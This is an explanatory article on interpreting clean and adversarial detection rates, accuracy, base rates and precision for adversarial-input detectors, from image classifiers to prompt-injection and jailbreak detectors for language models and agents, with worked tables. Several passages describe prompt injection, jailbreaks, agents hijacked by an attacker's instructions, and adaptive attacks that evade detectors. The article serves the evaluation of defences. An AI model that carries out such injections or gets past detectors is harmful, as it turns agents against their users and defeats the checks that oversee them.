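# Reading clean and adversarial detection rates together when accuracy is close to 100%

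## What accuracy, clean detection rate and adversarial detection rate measure

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered or written so that a machine-learning model will make a mistake on it. The standard example uses an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "truck" or "frog". The attacker changes the pixels of a truck picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier outputs "frog". One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, which marks each picture as either adversarial or clean, meaning that no attacker has altered or designed it. The classifier is then called the protected classifier. A test of the two together usually yields an accuracy, a clean detection rate and an adversarial detection rate. Each is a share of some group of test inputs, and many misreadings come from picking the wrong group.

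Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a recent version of this arrangement in *Learning to Verify*. Their detector uses a second neural network, the verifier, which also estimates a probability for every label. If the protected classifier outputs "truck", the detector's score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for "truck". A probability of 0.97 gives a score of 0.03 and a probability of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90, so a high score means that the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low probability.

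The detector flags an input when its score is above a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only clean pictures to set a threshold for each label, choosing the score that 95% of the clean calibration pictures with that label stayed below. This allows a false alarm on about 5% of clean pictures, and in their tests on three image collections the average false alarm rate was between 5.13% and 5.55%.

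Language models can have the same kind of alarm, for text instead of pictures. The attacker may be a user who writes a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get past the model's refusals, or a third party who writes a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in an email or web page that the model will read. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the text that software tools return to AI agents, such as calendar entries and bank transactions. One of them, PIGuard, has a default threshold of 0.5 and gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00. On one benchmark, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs. Because a task can involve several outputs and one alarm is enough to stop it, those false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

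A language model "errs", roughly, when it does what the attacker wanted. The detector's figures do not show whether that happened. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) interprets a jailbreak detector's detection rate as attack prompts caught, not harmful outputs prevented. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 safeguards for language models, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) go further and say that a detector should block jailbreaks whether or not they work.

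### Four outcomes and the fractions built from them

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates two views of a detector. The ranking view is about whether adversarial prompts score higher than clean ones. AUROC measures this without a threshold, as the probability that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one. The deployment view is about the decision to allow or block a prompt, and clean and adversarial detection rates belong to it. They are measured at one threshold, and a different threshold would give different rates from the same scores.

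Once the threshold is fixed, every test input falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented and assume a test with 1,000 clean inputs and 50 adversarial ones.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 10 (false positive) | 990 (true negative) | 1,000 |
| Adversarial input | 45 (true positive) | 5 (false negative) | 50 |

"Positive" in these names means that the alarm went off, as in a medical test, and has nothing to do with good news. The detector's figures follow from the cells:

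| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Value | Usual name in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean detection rate | clean inputs let through: 990 | all clean inputs: 1,000 | 99.0% | true negative rate, specificity |
| False alarm rate | clean inputs flagged: 10 | all clean inputs: 1,000 | 1.0% | false positive rate (FPR) |
| Adversarial detection rate | adversarial inputs flagged: 45 | all adversarial inputs counted: 50 | 90.0% | true positive rate (TPR), recall |
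| Detector accuracy | correct decisions of both kinds: 1,035 | all test inputs: 1,050 | 98.6% | accuracy |

The clean detection rate and the false alarm rate add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. The third row includes the word "counted" because some papers leave out attacks that failed to fool the protected classifier.

Clean accuracy is the fraction of clean inputs that the protected classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack, which papers often call robust accuracy, is the same fraction for adversarial inputs. The four cells don't determine either figure. The counts above are compatible with a classifier that labels 970 of the 1,000 clean pictures correctly and with one that labels only 600 correctly.

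### Whose accuracy?

"Accuracy" alone may refer to the classifier or the detector, and some papers report both. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) computes detector accuracy as (TP + TN)/N, the share of all test inputs that the detector judges correctly. One version of the method has a detector accuracy of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The paper also lists a clean accuracy of 87.00% for that version, which is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

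A classifier and a detector can both have accuracy close to 100% for largely unrelated reasons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses "accuracy" for both a handwritten-digit classifier, which reached 99.4%, and a detector on the same digits, which reached 98% in spotting adversarial ones. The classifier did well because the digits are easy to read, while the detector had trained on examples of the same method it was tested on, whose alterations were easy to detect on plain digit images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still reached 91.5%, but detectors of this type had to flag 40% of the clean pictures to catch 70% of the adversarial ones.

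A detector can also work very well when the classifier is mediocre. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested a statistical detector with several classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One classifier, VGG16, labelled only 73.3% of the clean pictures correctly. The detector caught 99.9% of the adversarial pictures made against VGG16 and raised a false alarm on 0.3% of the clean ones.

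High accuracy can also accompany a low detection rate. In a study by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, a classifier of house numbers reached 96.74% accuracy, but its detector caught only 24.80% of the adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 1%. The 2019 detector's 99.9% does not show that it is better, because it was measured against an attack on the classifier alone, while Vashagh and Razavi-Far used adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the detector. A cleaner comparison is within their own study, where the least accurate classifier across three image collections (74.26%) had the highest detection rate (28.97%). Three collections are too few to establish a trend, but they show that neither figure can be guessed from the other.

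A weak classifier can even cause a high detection rate. The KoALA detector flags a picture when two ways of classifying it disagree. In one configuration, Li and Shoukry found that it flagged 94% of adversarial pictures while accuracy under attack was very low. They attribute this to the attack leaving the two classifications close to random guesses, which seldom agree.

When a test report gives a single accuracy without saying whether it is the detector's or the classifier's, the detection rates can sometimes settle the question. A detector's accuracy is calculated over clean and adversarial inputs together, so it must lie between the clean detection rate and the adversarial detection rate. VGG16's 73.3% is far below both detection rates, 99.7% and 99.9%, so it cannot be the detector's accuracy on that test. An accuracy between the two rates could be either the detector's or the classifier's.

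Two other uses of the word "accuracy" can confuse readers. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of detectors for images, defines the detection rate as "the accuracy of the detector" and computes it on adversarial inputs alone. Under that definition, the invented detector would have an accuracy of 90.0% (if all 50 attacks had fooled the classifier) instead of 98.6%. In *Learning to Verify*, "verifier accuracy" is the share of clean pictures that the verifier would itself label correctly. This differs from both the protected classifier's accuracy and the alarm's.

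### Two opposite meanings of "detection rate" on clean inputs

For adversarial inputs, "detection rate" nearly always means the share that the detector flags. For clean inputs, it can mean either the share flagged or the share not flagged.

Roth and colleagues use "detection rate" to mean how often their method classifies an input as adversarial, whether or not it is. For their most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, they report detection rates of 0.2% on clean images and 99.1% on attacked ones. The 0.2% is a false alarm rate, and a very good one. A reader who took it for the share of clean images recognised as clean would wrongly conclude that the method flags almost every clean image.

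In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) define the clean detection rate the opposite way. They study classifiers of particle collisions, where an "event" is the record of one collision and the adversarial events are simulated ones that they deliberately altered. Their "clean-sample detection efficiency" is the fraction of clean events that the detector classifies as non-adversarial, so a high value is good. On a small artificial data set, they report an efficiency of 0.788 on clean events and 0.568 on adversarial ones. The detector therefore wrongly flags about one in five clean events, whereas under the 2019 usage 0.788 would mean that it wrongly flags almost four in five.

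The labels in the data can cause the same mix-up. Bechtle and colleagues label clean events 1 and adversarial events 0. Standard software treats the class with label 1 as "positive", so the true positive rate it computes on such data would be the share of clean events let through.

From here on, clean detection rate means the share of clean inputs that the detector correctly lets through, as in the physics study, and false alarm rate means the share that it wrongly flags. In these terms, the 2019 result is a clean detection rate of 99.8% and an adversarial detection rate of 99.1%. The physics study's rates are 78.8% and 56.8%, respectively.

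### Why papers report detection at a 1% false alarm rate

The practice of reporting two error rates for a detector comes partly from advice that Carlini and Wagner gave in 2017, after re-examining ten detection methods. They argued that accuracy alone is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless.

Two detectors can have the same accuracy but make very different errors. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial inputs, one detector flags 200 adversarial inputs and no clean ones. It makes 1,200 correct decisions out of 2,000 (200 adversarial plus 1,000 clean), or 60%. A second detector flags 950 adversarial inputs and 750 clean ones, and also makes 1,200 correct decisions (950 adversarial plus 250 clean). An operator can act on any alarm from the first detector in this test because every one is genuine, while the second detector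 would turn away three out of four ordinary users.

Carlini and Wagner describe the useful case as a high true positive rate with no false alarms, though "high" is a little generous. If a detector has 60% accuracy and no false alarms, its adversarial detection rate is at most 60%, and it is only 20% on a test split evenly between clean and adversarial inputs. Their point still holds, since a detector that catches a fifth of attacks without flagging any clean inputs may well be worth running.

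They recommended that authors report both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, or at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, so that readers can compare detectors on equal terms. They preferred the whole curve of one rate against the other. Nine years later, *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes another detector of adversarial inputs, still reports the true positive rate at the 1% point because security applications need few false alarms. It also reports the false positive rate at which the detector catches 95% of attacks. Liu uses the 1% point for prompt injection because a detector that screens every tool output processes far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

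A false alarm rate of 1% is a clean detection rate of 99%. When authors follow the advice, they set the clean detection rate near 100% themselves, so it is no evidence of a good detector. Their finding is the adversarial detection rate at that setting. Roth and colleagues likewise choose thresholds that cap false alarms, at 1% for instance, and then maximise detection. A reader who sees a clean detection rate of 99% should check whether it was fixed in advance by the choice of threshold.

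### "Near ceiling" as a count of errors

Percentages close to 100% are easier to judge as numbers of errors. An accuracy of 99.4% means 60 errors on 10,000 inputs, the size of the MNIST test set, but only 3 errors on 500 inputs. Sixty errors are enough to sort by type and check for patterns, while 3 are too few. One more error would lower the accuracy to 99.39% on the larger set and to 99.2% on the smaller one.

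Small clean test sets are common in practice. Liu ran the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, on 339 harmless tool outputs and measured a false alarm rate of 0.6%, or 2 outputs. The clean detection rate was therefore 99.4%, and one more false alarm would have lowered it to 99.1%.

The adversarial part of a test is often even smaller. In the invented table, one more missed attack would lower detector accuracy from 98.6% to 98.5% and the adversarial detection rate from 90% to 88%.

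## Why one figure near 100% can hide poor detection

One more missed attack barely changes detector accuracy in the invented test because 1,000 of its 1,050 inputs are clean. The other 50 are adversarial, so the test's attack share, the proportion of its inputs that are adversarial, is about 4.8%. That share determines how much each detection rate counts towards accuracy.

Suppose a test has N inputs and an attack share of p. It then contains (1 − p)N clean inputs and pN adversarial ones. The detector is right about the clean inputs it lets through, which number (1 − p)N × clean detection rate, and about the adversarial inputs it flags, which number pN × adversarial detection rate. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the detector accuracy A:

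A = (1 − p) × clean detection rate + p × adversarial detection rate

For the invented test, the formula gives 0.952 × 99.0% + 0.048 × 90.0% = 98.6%. It applies to the detector's accuracy, not to the combined accuracy of the classifier and detector. Both sides of the formula must include the same adversarial inputs.

The same detector would be 94.5% accurate on a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, and 98.9% accurate on a test with 1% attacks. A rise in accuracy from one paper to the next may therefore mean only that the second test had a smaller share of attacks.

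The formula also limits how bad the adversarial detection rate can be. The worst case for a given accuracy is that every error is a missed attack, so that the clean detection rate is 100%. Putting 100% into the formula and solving for the other rate gives:

adversarial detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/p

An accuracy of 99% on 10,000 inputs means 100 errors. What those errors could mean depends on how many attacks the test contains:

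| Attack share | Attacks among 10,000 inputs | Lowest adversarial detection rate compatible with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 80% |
| 2% | 200 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 0% |

In the last row, a program that never raised an alarm would reach 99% accuracy.

Published tests often have far more attacks than that. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents acting on an attacker's instructions. In the test sets with both kinds of input, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the total. At 16.5%, an accuracy of 99% would guarantee an adversarial detection rate of at least 93.9%. At 86.3%, clean inputs are the minority, and the clean detection rate could be as low as 92.7% if all the errors were on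 them. So 99% accuracy would be fairly informative on any of these tests, but it is nearly worthless on a test that imitates ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

A reader who knows the accuracy, the clean detection rate and the attack share p can solve the formula for a missing adversarial detection rate, but dividing by p magnifies rounding errors. The invented test's rounded figures give 90.6% instead of 90.0%. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, rounding the accuracy to one decimal place could shift the result by five percentage points either way.

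### What balanced accuracy and Youden's J repair

Balanced accuracy is the average of the clean and adversarial detection rates. It equals the accuracy the detector would have on a test with 50% attacks. Youden's J is the sum of the two rates minus 1, or the adversarial detection rate minus the false alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags inputs at random. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank detectors in the same order. A program that never raises an alarm has 99% accuracy on a test with 1% attacks, but its balanced accuracy is 50% and its J is 0.

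*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing "judges", classifiers used for tasks such as checking language models' answers for rule violations. In one of the paper's cases, 83 of 1,000 answers are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the acceptable answers, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because acceptable answers outnumber violations eleven to one, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

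That is the right choice for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models break a rule. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J, so a judge with a higher J shrinks real differences less.

Another of their cases shows why guarding a system is a different job. Among 1,000 answers with 200 violations, judge A catches 50 and wrongly flags 20 acceptable answers. Judge B catches 40 and wrongly flags none. A scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy. Suppose the two were attack detectors with the same rates, screening 100,000 inputs of which 100 were attacks. A would catch 25 attacks and raise about 2,500 false alarms. B would catch 20 and raise no false alarms, provided its false-alarm rate stayed at the zero measured on 800 acceptable answers, so most operators would surely choose B.

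J gives the same weight to a percentage point of false alarms as to a percentage point of missed attacks. A detector with a clean detection rate of 99.9% and an adversarial detection rate of 90% has a J of 0.899. Swapping the two rates gives the same J, but the detector then blocks one clean input in ten instead of one in a thousand. Balanced accuracy also gives the 50 attacks in the invented test as much total weight as the 1,000 clean inputs, so one more missed attack lowers it by 1 percentage point, while one more false alarm lowers it by 0.05 percentage points.

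### A perfect rate on one side

Quoting one of the two detection rates instead of a summary does not help, because a detector can catch every attack by flagging nearly everything. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to this at one end of their range.

The method uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest label score and the next highest. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change as the picture changes, so an attacker who can alter the picture only slightly can push it across the border between two labels, but not far past it. The detector therefore flags pictures close to a border. To catch larger alterations, it has to flag a wider band around the border, which contains more clean pictures.

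The simpler of their two practical detectors gave these results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The detection rate counts only attacks that changed the classifier's answer, and the size of the alteration is its overall length across all pixels.

| Largest alteration guarded against | Adversarial detection rate | False alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
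| 0.3 | 100% | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 17.0% | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 47.0% | 0.53 |
| 3.0 | 100% | 81.0% | 0.19 |

The detection rate was 100% for all four attack methods at every size tested. On CIFAR-10 it never fell below 98.8%, but false alarms rose from 15.3% to 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues report both rates throughout. They point out that a detector that flagged every input would also satisfy their definition of guaranteed detection.

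A detection rate near 100% can also hide progress. When the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on adversarial images, the second detector's false alarm rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2% at an alteration size of 0.5. The detection rate was 99.6%, so a reader who looked only at that figure would have missed the improvement.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) describes an early forensic detector with the opposite pattern. The detector uses a technique from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and averages the differences between prediction and picture, since altered pixels tend to fit their surroundings less well. The researchers set the threshold at the highest average found in 50,000 clean training pictures of digits. No clean picture in any of their tests exceeded it, so they reported only the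 adversarial detection rate.

Leaving out the clean detection rate was reasonable, because it was 100% throughout and didn't show how well the detector caught attacks. Against an ordinary classifier, the detector caught none of the adversarial pictures when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It caught 52.9% at 0.10 and all of them at 0.20. Against a classifier that had trained on attacked pictures, it caught only 4.7% even at 0.30. How low a false alarm rate the perfect record on clean pictures proves is a separate question.

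### How many alarms are real

Each detection rate covers inputs of one true type, either clean or adversarial. Someone who responds to alarms instead needs to know what share of alarms come from real attacks. Papers call this share precision.

Precision can also mislead on its own. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared prompt-injection detectors, including a simple keyword matcher. On the standard test, the matcher's precision was 100%, but it caught only 3.5% of the injections.

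Precision depends on the attack share in use, which can be very different from the attack share in the test. If q is the attack share in use, real alarms make up q × adversarial detection rate of all inputs, and false alarms make up (1 − q) × false alarm rate. Hence:

share of alarms that are real = (q × adversarial detection rate) / (q × adversarial detection rate + (1 − q) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean inputs, in traffic with one attack per 1,000 inputs. In 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. Its accuracy on this traffic is 99.0% and its balanced accuracy is 97%.

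Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when judging a test for it. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

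For his main example, Axelsson assumed a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. With perfect detection but one false alarm per 1,000 clean records, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still pay attention to them. He concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed intrusions do. *Beyond AUROC* still cites his paper in its work on jailbreak detectors.

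He also calculated the chance that an input is clean when the detector raises no alarm. This chance is close to 100% with almost any detector. In the example with 100,000 inputs, 99.995% of the inputs let through are clean, but 99.9% would be clean without a detector.

Axelsson acknowledged that the attack share in his example was an assumption, and operators today rarely know theirs precisely either. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of attack shares. If a detector stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through, 47.6% of its interventions are justified when one interaction in 100 is an attack, but only 8.3% are when one in 1,000 is. The paper also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.

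The clean detection rate may also differ between testing and use. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, at a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, 7.6% of its alarms were real, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved the share of real alarms between 3.9% and 11.7%. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on their standard test. F1 combines precision with the adversarial detection rate and doesn't count the clean inputs that the detector lets through. The same detector wrongly flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security topics. Shire and Kim had picked those prompts to be difficult, so 31% doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary traffic, but a company whose users constantly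 ask about security might see a similar rate.

A detector can still be useful when most of its alarms are false, depending on what an alarm triggers. Ten false alarms for each attack may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second identity check, but probably not if it blocks a customer or wakes an engineer.

### Differences near 100% are ratios of errors

Raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the errors (from 10 per 1,000 to 5), while the same half-point increase from 50.0% to 50.5% removes only 1% of them. When accuracy is close to 100%, the useful comparison is therefore the ratio of the error rates.

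The effect on alarms shows why. These figures again assume 95% detection and one attack per 1,000 inputs:

| Clean detection rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 999 | 9% |
| 99.5% | 500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 90% |

The last improvement, of less than a tenth of a percentage point, raises the share of the detector's alarms that are correct from 50% to 90%.

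At an adversarial detection rate of 99.0%, one attack in 100 gets past the detector, and at 99.5% one in 200 does. If attacks succeed or fail independently, an attacker needs twice as many tries on average to get one through at 99.5%.

Error ratios should be calculated separately for each detection rate, because accuracy combines false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a test has 1,000 inputs, 20 of which are attacks, and a detector raises 5 false alarms and misses 5 attacks. A new version raises no false alarms but misses the same 5 attacks. Accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.5% and the number of errors halves, but the adversarial detection rate is still 75%.

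A ratio of very small counts can mislead, though. Prompt Guard 2 raised two false alarms in Liu's test, so a detector that raised one would have half its false alarm rate because of a single output.

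## How classifier and detector combine into one system

In deployment, every input goes through both the classifier and the detector. Someone who receives a wrong label has no reason to care which one failed, so the two need a joint score.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, define separate system accuracies for clean and adversarial inputs. System clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the detector lets through. System accuracy under attack is the share of adversarial inputs that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags. Under these definitions, adding a detector can never raise accuracy on clean inputs or lower accuracy under attack.

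An adversarial input therefore defeats the system only if it fools the classifier and escapes the detector. The undetected success rate is the share of all attack attempts that do both, and it equals 100% minus system accuracy under attack. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting this rate because the adversarial detection rate alone is not enough, since failed attacks don't need to be detected. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) uses the same quantity but in one part calls it a false positive rate, because "positive" there means that the detector accepts an input as natural.

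### The same detection rate can stop all attacks or only most of them

Adversarial inputs fall into two groups. The classifier labels some correctly despite the attack, and these count as handled whatever the detector does. The rest fool the classifier and count as handled only if the detector flags them. Adding the two gives an exact identity:

system accuracy under attack = accuracy under attack + share of adversarial inputs that fool the classifier and set off the alarm

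The last share is a share of all adversarial inputs, not only of the successful ones.

In the invented test, the detector flagged 45 of 50 adversarial inputs. Suppose the classifier labelled 20 of the 50 correctly, so 30 attacks succeeded. If the five missed inputs were all failed attacks, the detector caught all 30 successful ones, and system accuracy under attack is 40% (labelled correctly) + 60% (successful attacks caught) = 100%. If the five missed inputs were all successful attacks, the detector caught only 25 successful ones, and system accuracy is 40% + 50% = 90%. The adversarial detection rate is 90% in both cases, but the undetected success rate is 0% in the first and 10% in the second.

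System accuracy under attack is at least the larger of the classifier's accuracy under attack and the adversarial detection rate, because the system handles an input correctly if either the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. It is at most the sum of the two rates, or 100% if the sum is larger, and it reaches that maximum when the classifier and detector succeed on as few of the same inputs as possible.

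A detection rate of 99% puts system accuracy under attack between 99% and 100% for any classifier. Within this narrow range, the undetected success rate could still be anything from zero to one attack in 100. When every attack fools the classifier, the two limits coincide, and system accuracy under attack equals the adversarial detection rate.

### Multiplying the rates assumes independence

Multiplying the share of attacks that fool the classifier by the share that escape the detector gives the undetected success rate only if the detector misses the same proportion of successful attacks as of failed ones. For the invented test, this calculation gives 60% × 10% = 6%, or three attacks out of 50. The actual rate may differ because both components respond to the same altered picture, and many detectors use the classifier's internal signals.

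Yun and colleagues used an adaptive attack to check the assumption on three classifiers trained on adversarial images. Their detector tries to reconstruct a network's earlier layers from its last one, and checks how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed.

| Accuracy under attack, classifier alone | Adversarial detection rate | Range allowed by the separate rates | Estimate assuming independence | Measured system accuracy under attack |
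|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 72.13–78.97% | 74.03% | 77.44% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 63.74–76.45% | 68.34% | 74.57% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 73.03–100% | 88.10% | 83.08% |

The estimate was too low by 3.4 and 6.2 percentage points for the two weaker classifiers and too high by 5.0 points for the strongest. The overestimate is the dangerous error because more attacks succeeded undetected (16.9%) than independence predicts (11.9%).

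The identity shows where the errors come from. With the first classifier, 93.16 of every 100 attacks succeeded. The detector raised system accuracy under attack by 70.60 points, so it flagged 70.60 of those 93.16 attacks, or 76%. It flagged only 22% of the failed ones. With the third classifier, it flagged 62% of the successful attacks and 82% of the failed ones. The two detection rates are almost equal (72.13% and 73.03%), but many of the alarms with the third classifier were for attacks that had already failed.

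A detection rate measured with one classifier also need not hold for another. Here it varied by nine points across the three.

### False alarms can outnumber the classifier's errors

The system's accuracy on clean inputs is the classifier's clean accuracy minus the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the detector flags, so adding the detector can never raise it. The classifier's clean accuracy and the detector's false alarm rate give only a range for the system's accuracy, because some false alarms may be on inputs that the classifier got wrong anyway.

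Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.43% and its detector has a false alarm rate of 3.98%. Among 10,000 clean pictures, the classifier mislabels 57 and the detector flags 398. If the detector flags none of the 57 mislabeled pictures, the system loses 398 correct answers and keeps 9,545, or 95.45%. If it flags all 57, the system loses 341 correct answers and keeps 9,602, or 96.02%.

False alarms outnumber classifier errors by about seven to one, so a better classifier would hardly help. Even a perfect classifier would leave the system's clean accuracy at 96.02%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would add about two percentage points. A reader who saw only the classifier's 99.43% accuracy would expect about one failure in 175 clean pictures, but the system fails on at least one in 26.

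Real detectors usually fall between the two extremes. Qin and colleagues protected a classifier of handwritten digits with a detector that reconstructs each picture from the classifier's answer and flags it if the reconstruction is poor. They set the threshold to flag 5% of clean validation pictures. The classifier mislabelled 0.6% of clean test pictures, and 0.2% were both mislabelled and let through, so the detector caught about two thirds of the classifier's mistakes. If the detector also flagged 5% of the clean test pictures, system clean accuracy was about 94.8%, compared with 94.4% if it had caught no mistakes.

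System clean accuracy does not improve when the detector rejects a clean picture that the classifier has mislabelled, because a clean picture without a correct answer counts as an error either way. An operator may well prefer an alarm to a wrong label, though. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) regard rejecting mislabelled clean pictures as reasonable, so they set their thresholds by the share of correctly classified clean pictures that the system rejects.

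### What a detector costs and gains

Yun and colleagues measured both sides on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 92.49%. They used four standard attacks that ignore the detector. FGSM alters the picture in one step, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while PGD takes many small steps. CW (named after Carlini and Wagner) tries to push the score of a wrong label above that of the right one, and AutoAttack runs several attacks together. At a false alarm rate of 5%, system clean accuracy was about 88.7%, and the results under attack were:

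| Attack | Accuracy under attack, classifier alone | Adversarial detection rate | System accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.75% | 84.84% | 90.80% |
| CW | 47.17% | 90.46% | 96.14% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 99.27% | 99.27% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 88.86% | 88.86% |

Under PGD, the detector raised accuracy from 0% to 99.27%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3.79 points. The drop was less than five points because about a quarter of the false alarms were for pictures that the classifier had mislabelled.

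A detection rate alone doesn't show how often an attack gets past both the detector and the classifier. The detection rates in the CW and AutoAttack rows differ by only 1.6 points, but the undetected success rate is 3.86% for CW and 11.14% for AutoAttack, almost three times as high. Many of the CW pictures that escaped the detector hadn't fooled the classifier, whereas every AutoAttack picture had.

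Allowing more false alarms brought quickly diminishing returns against PGD. At a false alarm rate of 50%, system clean accuracy was 48.70% and system accuracy under attack was 99.95%. Compared with the 5% setting, clean accuracy was 40 points lower, while undetected successes fell from 73 to 5 per 10,000 attacks. Against AutoAttack, the same change reduced them from 1,114 to 613. All these gains apply to attackers who ignore the detector. When the team attacked the classifier and detector together, system accuracy under attack at 5% false alarms was only 21–23%.

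### The best setting depends on how common attacks are

Overall system accuracy combines the two sides in the same way as detector accuracy does. If p is the attack share:

overall system accuracy = (1 − p) × system clean accuracy + p × system accuracy under attack

Yun and colleagues calculated it for FGSM at several false alarm rates and attack shares. (Their figures for the 5% setting differ slightly from those in the previous table.)

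| False alarm rate | System clean accuracy | System accuracy under attack | Overall, 0.1% attacks | Overall, 10% attacks | Overall, 50% attacks | Overall, 90% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 91.75% | 89.74% | 81.60% | 73.46% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 88.53% | 88.83% | 90.04% | 91.24% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 84.61% | 85.87% | 90.93% | 95.99% |
| 20% | 76.07% | 99.42% | 76.09% | 78.40% | 87.74% | 97.08% |

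The best false alarm rate is 1% when at most a tenth of inputs are attacks, 10% when half are, and 20% when nine tenths are. Setting the formula equal for two rows gives the attack share at which they perform equally well. The 5% setting is better than the 1% setting when more than about 14% of inputs are attacks, and the 10% setting is better than the 5% setting above about 41%.

At an attack share of 0.1%, overall accuracy is higher with a detector that lets through more than a quarter of attacks as undetected successes than with one that lets through fewer than 3%. It is higher still without a detector. The classifier alone has a clean accuracy of 92.49% and an accuracy under attack of 25.75%, which gives an overall accuracy of 92.42%.

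This happens because overall accuracy counts a false alarm and a successful attack as equally bad. Among a million inputs that include 1,000 attacks, about 286 attacks succeed at the 1% setting and 27 at the 10% setting. The 10% setting therefore prevents about 260 more attacks, but it leaves about 71,600 more clean inputs without a correct answer, or roughly 280 for each additional attack it stops. An operator has to decide how many false alarms one prevented attack is worth.

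### A guarantee for an unknown attack share

Operators who do not know the attack share can ask for the lowest overall accuracy they might get. Yun and colleagues prove that it is never below the product of the two system accuracies:

overall system accuracy ≥ system clean accuracy × system accuracy under attack

As the attack share rises from 0 to 1, overall accuracy moves in a straight line from system clean accuracy to system accuracy under attack, so it is lowest at one of those two ends. Neither end is below the product, because multiplying an accuracy by a number between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. Overall accuracy therefore cannot fall below the product at any attack share.

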